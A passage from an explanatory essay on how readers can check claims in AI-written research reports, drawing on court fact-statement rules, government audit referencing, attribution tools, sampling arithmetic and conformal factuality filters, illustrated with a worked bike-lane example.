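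The Southern District of Indiana had such a rule from 1998 to 2002. According to Judge David Hamilton, lawyers there filed many hundreds of facts and debated each one for paragraphs. In one routine case, the defendant tried to dispute 582 of the plaintiff's 675 facts. Two judges from Alaska, which had no such rule, also heard many cases in Arizona, which did. They reported that Arizona's procedure took longer and was less satisfactory, and Arizona's judges began to reconsider it.

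Part of this trouble comes from the lawyers' incentives. A company can gain by listing hundreds of facts, because the employee has to pay a lawyer to answer each one. A research agent has no opponent to wear down, but a program can easily split a report into hundreds of claims, and the reader then has just as many to work through.

Wilken's point about immaterial facts also applies when there is no opponent. A program that keeps only important, checkable claims would discard background that a reader may need to understand the rest. Repetition could also be a problem. If an AI agent supplies both a report and a separate list of its claims, a careful reader has to read the same facts twice and match them up.

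Hamilton thought the system could work if lawyers had to put the statement of facts inside the brief, where page limits would force them to be concise. Each fact would then stay next to the argument that uses it, and an employee could answer a list of isolated facts by pointing to the whole brief as circumstantial evidence.

The Civil Rules Advisory Committee's *Minutes* (2009) show that Judge Baylson, whose subcommittee had worked on the proposal, accepted in February 2009 that the proposal's critics had made solid points. That spring the committee dropped point-counterpoint, though it still called the procedure worthy and said it often works well. It left the local rules in place. Other judges were enthusiastic about those rules, and Cooper suspects that their success depends on the habits of local lawyers.

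The committee rejected a compulsory national list but kept the requirement to cite particular parts of the record as evidence, and moved that requirement to a more prominent place in the rule. In its notes on the new rule, the committee also explains that once a court has settled which facts are beyond dispute, the court must still determine their legal consequences and the inferences they permit.

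### Did the lists change the outcomes?

The committee had also asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to compare districts with different rules. *Report on Summary Judgment Practice Across Districts with Variations in Local Rules* (Cecil and Cort, 2008) analysed 45,827 motions in cases that ended in the 2006 fiscal year. The table groups the districts by who had to use the numbered format. "Granted" includes motions granted in part. The last row adds up the report's separate percentages.

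| | Both sides | Only the side asking for judgment | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 20 | 34 | 37 |
| Median time to a ruling | 23 weeks | 17 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Granted, as a share of motions granted or denied | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| The same share in employment discrimination cases | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Granted, as a share of all motions filed in employment discrimination cases | 46% | 35% | 35% |

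If numbered facts hid the inferences that employees rely on, employers should win more often in the first group. Employers and other defendants filed about 90% of the motions in these cases, so the grant rate is a fair guide to how often they won. Grant rates differ by only two or three percentage points among motions that a judge granted or denied. The difference is 11 points among all motions filed, because judges in the first group left fewer without a ruling.

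The better comparison depends on why those judges ruled more often. Cecil and Cort suggest that the format may make motions easier to decide or lead lawyers to file better ones. When they counted cases instead of motions, they found no large differences in how many had a motion granted or ended through summary judgment.

Judges in the first group took a median of 15 weeks to rule after receiving the last brief, compared with nine weeks in each of the other groups. This seems to support the Alaska judges, but Cecil and Cort warn against attributing the differences to the local rules. The first group's judges also had more pending cases, and even cases without any such motion took longer in their districts.

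These statistics can't settle whether lists hide reasoning, because they don't measure whether the judges understood the arguments or ruled correctly. The testimony of judges who had worked with both formats is better evidence. People with strong views are more likely to testify, but several of these judges came from courts that had tried the list format for years and given it up.

### How auditors check every sentence

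The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, links every sentence in its reports to evidence without giving readers a list. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact Based Information* (2019) explains that the team writing a report must connect each sentence to the evidence for it, a process called indexing. Teams once did this with a marked-up draft and binders of documents, and now do it electronically. In the second stage, called referencing, an analyst who did not work on the report examines each link and passes or fails each sentence.

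GAO's *Report Content*, part of the US standards for government audits, recommends referencing as one way to make reports accurate. The reviewer, an experienced auditor independent of the audit, checks three things:

- The report gives facts, figures and dates correctly.
- The evidence in the audit's files adequately supports the findings.
- The conclusions and recommendations follow logically from the evidence.

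The last check matters because the standards treat a conclusion as an inference from the findings, not just a summary of them, so its strength depends on sound logic as well as evidence. A reviewer of the Riverton report would trace the 12 km to the council notice and the injuries to the register, redo the division that gives 20%, and then have to judge whether the "therefore" is justified. Since the draft is still continuous prose, the conclusion is next to the facts meant to support it.

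The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits companies that supply the American military, made this a formal procedure in its *Independent Reference Review Checklist and Certification* (2011). The reviewer must not have worked on the audit and must not report directly to its supervisor. The reviewer traces all factual information to the working papers and, where appropriate, to the original documents, then lists any deficiencies. If the audit team disagrees, it must record its reasons, and an unresolved dispute can go up through three levels of management. The agency can't issue the report until the review has been signed off, and the reviewer must also check any significant late changes.

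The checklist is weaker on reasoning than the definition. None of its 11 questions is directly about whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The closest two are whether the conclusions in the report and the working papers are consistent, and whether the auditor's opinion is consistent with the tests and their results. The Riverton conclusion could pass both, because the working papers might contain the same conclusion, and a 20% fall in injuries is consistent with safer lanes, even though it is also consistent with lanes that had no effect.

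The San Diego Office of the City Auditor splits the review of a draft report between two people, according to its *Reporting Audit Results*. A supervisor first judges whether the draft's argument is logical and sound. Later, an auditor from outside the project goes through an indexed copy word by word to confirm that the evidence supports the text. This seems sensible, because someone tracing figures line by line can easily lose sight of the argument.

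Audit standards also address omissions, which neither a list nor a set of links would reveal. GAO requires auditors to disclose any significant fact they know if omitting it could mislead a knowledgeable reader. If Riverton's auditors knew that injuries had fallen just as much in neighbouring towns, they would have to report it. But the requirement wouldn't help if nobody had checked those towns.

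These documents describe what auditors should do, but give no figures for how many errors referencing catches or how many of those are errors of reasoning. Readers must also trust the reviewer, because the index normally stays in the auditors' files. An AI company could have a second model do the referencing, but a similar model might accept the same bad inference.

### Prose that opens on request

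An AI-written report could use continuous prose and still let readers see the evidence. In *LAQuer* (short for "Localized Attribution Queries"), Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) propose letting readers select any words in a machine-written text and ask for their source. Most systems attach citations to whole sentences in advance, so a reader who doubts one detail has to read the sources for the whole sentence.

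In the paper's example, an AI answer about labelling genetically modified food contains the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". The same sentence also makes a claim about confusion and distrust, which comes from a different website. When the reader selects only the first part, the software works in two steps:

1. It rewrites the selection so that it can stand alone, replacing "They" with "consumers".
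2. It searches the sources for passages that support the rewritten statement. If the system recorded links while writing, it searches only the linked text.

This should give readers less to read. In a set of news summaries whose sources people had marked by hand, the evidence for a single fact averaged 128 characters, 45% less than the 231 for a whole summary sentence. The paper reports a 54% reduction because it compares the 128 characters with the full source sentences behind a single fact.

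Hirsch and colleagues tested the software on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. No readers took part. A language model split each text into facts, about 2.6 per sentence, and a program matched each fact to words that a reader might have selected. The researchers then judged 20 examples themselves for each row of the table. The word counts leave out common words such as "the".

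| Text and evidence shown | Average length | Facts with enough support |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all the sources | 1,682 words | 91.5% |
| Summaries, passages the software found | 32 words | 39.0% |
| Answers, all the sources | 4,637 words | 90.9% |
| Answers, passages the software found | 38 words | 59.5% |

The software reduced the reading by a factor of about 50 for summaries and 120 for answers, but the short passages often weren't enough to establish the fact, usually because they lacked context. In one case, the software found passages about the issues in a confirmation hearing, but none mentioned that it was for the Supreme Court. Readers who didn't already know this would need to read more of the surrounding text, as with some of BLIP's passages.

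Recording links during writing did not solve the problem. When the system chose its source passages first and wrote from those, the evidence for a selected fact shrank to about 15 words for summaries and 17 for answers. The researchers themselves judged that only 32% of the facts in summaries and 50% of those in answers had enough support. Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

Another weakness would matter more to a reader with doubts. In the tests summarised in the table, the software returned a passage for every fact, even though the full sources did not support about 9% of the sampled facts. A passage that merely looks relevant could reassure the reader when an empty result would have been a useful warning.

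This is a particular risk with conclusions. If the Riverton councillor selected "The lanes therefore made cycling safer", the software would search the sources for a matching statement and might return the council's press release. The councillor would learn more from seeing the argument behind the sentence:

- **Claims it depends on:** the opening of the lanes, the 20% fall in injuries and the two bridge counts
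- **Unstated assumptions:** one Tuesday on one bridge reflects a year of cycling, and the lanes caused the fall
- **Evidence not in the report:** injury figures from towns without new lanes

Software could supply at least the first part. The data-analysis agent VeriGraph already stores the claims behind each inference and a stated reason for it. LAQuer, however, defines an answer as a passage from the sources, so it cannot return other claims from the same report.

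The SymGen experiment is the closest to a test of this design with people. Its basketball summaries were ordinary prose, with each number linked to its evidence. The links saved readers time but didn't help them catch more errors, and they covered only values from a table, not inferences. PaperTrail, which showed claims on separate cards, scored lower for usability than ordinary citations. That fits the idea that links should stay behind the prose, although the two interfaces also differed in other ways.

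When evidence opens only on request, the reader also has to decide what to question. A councillor who finds the "therefore" convincing has no reason to select it, but an audit reviewer has to pass or fail every sentence, including that one.

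## Which claims should be checked when there are too many?

Checking a report with 120 claims takes four hours at two minutes per claim, so a reader with one hour can check 30. The obvious plan is to pick the 30 at random, and how well that works depends on how many claims are false.

Suppose 6 of the 120 are false. The chance that a random 30 misses all six is

90/120 × 89/119 × 88/118 × 87/117 × 86/116 × 85/115 ≈ 0.17

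so the sample contains at least one of them 83% of the time. That is a decent test of whether the report is careless. But if only one claim is false, and the conclusion depends on it, the sample contains it only 25% of the time.

A report can also contain several false claims even if 30 random checks find no errors. Under the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the reader can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 30 checks that is 10%, or 12 of the 120 claims in this report. The exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of nine false claims. Both limits assume that the reader recognises a false claim on checking it, which even specialists often fail to do.

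Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a clean sample should raise a reader's confidence. Say the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the report has no errors or that it has a certain number of false claims. If a report with that many false claims would pass the check with probability *q*, then after a clean check

chance that the report has no errors = 1 ÷ (1 + *q*)

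When the alternative is six false claims, *q* is 0.17 and confidence rises from 50% to 85%. With a single false claim, *q* is 0.75 and confidence rises only to 57%, and the reader would have to check 107 of the 120 claims to reach 90%.

Longer reports make this worse. If a flawed report would contain two false claims, five clean checks give 82% confidence in a report of 10 claims and 53% in a report of 80. Bańka and Chudziak found the same effect in a simulation, but they assumed a perfect checker, so their result mostly confirms the arithmetic. Splitting claims more finely has a similar effect. If the lane length is the only error in the Riverton report, three random checks have a 43% chance of finding it among the 7 coarse claims and a 15% chance among the 20 fine ones, although each fine claim may be quicker to check.

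So the choice of claims matters more than their number. A reader who knows which claim is dangerous needs one check instead of 107.

### Checking what the conclusion depends on

A load-bearing claim is one that must be true for the report's main conclusion to hold. To find these claims, a reader can suppose that each claim in turn is false and ask whether the conclusion still holds.

Besides importance, the choice of which claims to check should depend on how likely each one is to be wrong and how long it takes to check. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes a score for deciding which scientific claims researchers should check next. The score multiplies several factors, including how uncertain a claim is and how much an error would matter, and divides by the resources the check would take. The table applies a simplified version to Riverton, with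 invented numbers. Damage runs from 0 (the conclusion is unaffected) to 1 (the conclusion no longer holds), and the score is 1,000 × chance of error × damage ÷ minutes to check.

| Claim | Chance of error | Damage | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lanes opened in May 2025. | 5% | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| Injuries fell from 50 to 40. | 5% | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| The lanes caused the fall. | 40% | 1 | 30 | 13.3 |
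| The bridge count rose from 1,000 to 1,300. | 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| The lanes are 12 km long. | 5% | 0.02 | 2 | 0.5 |

The lanes' opening date and length come from the same sentence and the same council notice, but only the date matters much. The argument would be the same if the lanes were 10 km long, but if they had opened in December, they could not explain a fall over the whole year.

The best order can also change as results come in. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which applicants claim priority for places and an office must decide whose claims to verify. If the office finds that the applicant with the higher claimed priority is telling the truth, that applicant gets the place whether or not a lower-priority rival is honest, so the office doesn't need to check the rival's claim. Similarly, if a reader finds that injuries fell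 just as much in towns without new lanes, the report's argument fails and the reader doesn't need to check the bridge count.

Huang and colleagues used a version of this ranking to save their specialists' time. They sampled 40 claims from each research report, favouring those that mattered to the report's thesis and those that an automatic checker flagged as risky.

Ranking works only if somebody knows which claims depend on which others. An agent that supplies the ranking may leave out an assumption it didn't notice making. "The lanes caused the fall" is in the table only because someone mapped the argument and added it. A program that ranked only the report's explicit claims would put the opening date and the injury figures at the top, and both are correct.

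### Sending people the doubtful claims

Software can instead check every claim and send those with low-confidence results to people. Human review can help with these claims, since people outperformed the fact-checking program in Google DeepMind's experiment on the sentences where its confidence was lowest.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) checked claims in stages. First, an automatic audit with a fixed budget compared claims by several research agents with their evidence, and left 198 records undecided. GPT-6 Astra then rechecked those records with web access. Of the 26 from an agent called XCIENTIST, it found support for 22, judged that one had drifted from its evidence, and left three undecided. Finally, people reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automatic labels.

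Most of XCIENTIST's doubtful claims were therefore fine, but the first audit had not found enough evidence for them. A second automatic pass with a larger budget can clear many such claims before anyone reviews them. Human reviewers still changed 6 of the 20 labels they saw, so the automatic labels needed checking.

This method misses errors in verdicts that the software rates as high-confidence, such as a Riverton conclusion it marks "supported" because of the council's press release. A reader could catch some of these errors by also checking a few high-confidence verdicts, starting with the claims that the report most depends on.

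### Dropping the doubtful claims

Instead of checking doubtful claims, a system can delete them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to do this with a statistical guarantee. Their method, conformal factuality, sets the cut-off for deletion using answers that people have already labelled:

1. A language model answers a set of questions, and a program splits each answer into claims.
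2. The program scores each claim. In the version that worked best, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
3. People label each claim as correct or incorrect.
4. For each answer, the program finds the lowest safe cut-off, meaning the lowest score at which it could cut without keeping a false claim. If the claims score 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the one scoring 3 is false, the safe cut-off is 4, and the true claim scoring 1 goes too.
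5. The program sorts the safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks one near the top. For *n* answers and a permitted failure rate α, it picks number (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 answers and α = 10%, that is the 46th.
6. For a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off and merges the rest into an answer.

The guarantee is that

P(every claim left in the new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

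The method works because the new answer also has a safe cut-off, although it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same pool as the other 50, its safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th-lowest labelled cut-off is therefore 46/51, or just over 90%.

The condition about the pool is called exchangeability, and the guarantee fails without it. The 90% is an average over questions and over sets of labelled answers, so the rate for a hard topic may be much lower. "Correct" means only that the claim follows from whatever reference the labellers used, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct.

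With GPT-4, the method raised the share of biographies without any false claim from about 25% to about 80% by removing roughly half of the claims. On maths problems, it gained about 15 percentage points by removing about 10% of the claims. A long report would probably lose more claims, because a single false claim with a high score raises the safe cut-off for the whole text.

### Keeping a claim only with its premises

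Deleting claims one at a time can leave a broken argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths solution that calculates a line's slope in two ways and then sets the results equal. The original method deletes the second calculation but keeps the step that begins "Setting these equal".

Coherent factuality requires each remaining claim to be deducible from the claims before it, together with the question and accepted facts. A language model first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The program applies a cut-off as before, but also deletes any claim that depends on a deleted one. The program sets the cut-off from labelled examples, counting an answer as a success only if every remaining claim is correct and properly supported. On competition maths problems, 90% of the filtered answers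 met this standard, and the method kept close to 80% of the claims.

For Riverton, the method would sensibly delete the conclusion if it deleted the injury figures. But a strict labeller would mark the conclusion as a failure anyway, because the other three sentences don't establish it. A filter trained on such labels would tend to delete conclusions like this one and leave a list of facts.

The graphs also may not work for reports. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because the facts in a biography mostly don't follow from one another. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs, also struggled with long solutions. Newer models may do better, but a research report is long and mixes biography-like facts with reasoning.

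More true claims are lost as the factuality target rises. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that coherent factuality with hand-designed scores removes up to 60% of the true claims at targets above 90%. A method that learns the scores from data kept up to 141% more claims. The maths solutions in the study had only about seven claims each.

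### What the 2026 tests found

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the exchangeability condition. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. That share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

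A company that used this method for reports would therefore need labelled reports similar to the ones it wanted to filter, and probably new ones each time it changed its agent. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off for each question, which may help when questions differ in difficulty, but it still needs labelled examples.

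Research agents search several times before they answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the filter after up to three rounds of searching. With a 95% target, 96% to 97% of answers passed, meaning they had no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% without the filter. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any claims left. In the worst case, with GPT-4o mini on real search queries, 90% of the answers were empty and so passed automatically. Only 72% of the rest passed.

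In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let the model decide when to search again. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on search queries.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Full support among answers that weren't empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
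| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |

On trivia questions, the 95% target kept 43% of GPT-6 Luna's claims.

The losses in these experiments are probably larger than they need to be, for two reasons. First, each cut-off came from only 30 labelled answers, so few that the rule for a 95% target picks the highest of the 30. Second, the score measures only how closely a claim resembles the retrieved text. "The lanes are 10 km long" resembles the council notice almost as closely as "The lanes are 12 km long", so the filter has to delete many claims to be sure of removing the false one. A better score would reduce these deletions, but a reader who needs a complete report would still be better served by a warning beside a doubtful claim than by its removal.

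### How much checking is worth the time?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, weighs the time spent on checking against the cost of missed errors. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a checker who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. Fixing an error costs *R* minutes and missing it costs *c* minutes later. The checker should continue until another minute of checking saves less than a minute, which gives

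best checking time = κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, *q*† is 0.85%. At these values, a draft with a 10% chance of error is worth about 12 minutes of checking, and a draft with a 1% chance is worth less than a minute.

In this model, a checker who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through errors at the rate *q*†, however good the agent is. A better agent saves checking time but doesn't make the final report more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody needs to check. Making errors easier to find saves time and also makes the report more accurate. If evidence links cut κ from 5 minutes to 4, *q*† falls to 0.68%, and the draft with a 10% chance of error needs about 11 minutes of checking instead of 12.

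Trusting a draft too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A checker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A checker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of the model, but the reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. It checked briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each one. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the prompt gave that rate, no errors got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It tended to check every figure or none, although choosing well helped. When allowed a single lookup, it caught 32%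 of the errors, while a random lookup would have landed on the incorrect figure 15% of the time.

The same formula can set priorities within a report. Suppose a wrong lane length would waste an hour of the Riverton council's time and a wrong conclusion would waste 100 hours, with κ and *R* as before and a 5% chance of error in each. Then it's worth spending about 20 minutes checking the conclusion and no time checking the length. But the model assumes that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any error, so the checker has to spend those 20 minutes looking for figures from other towns rather than rereading the report.
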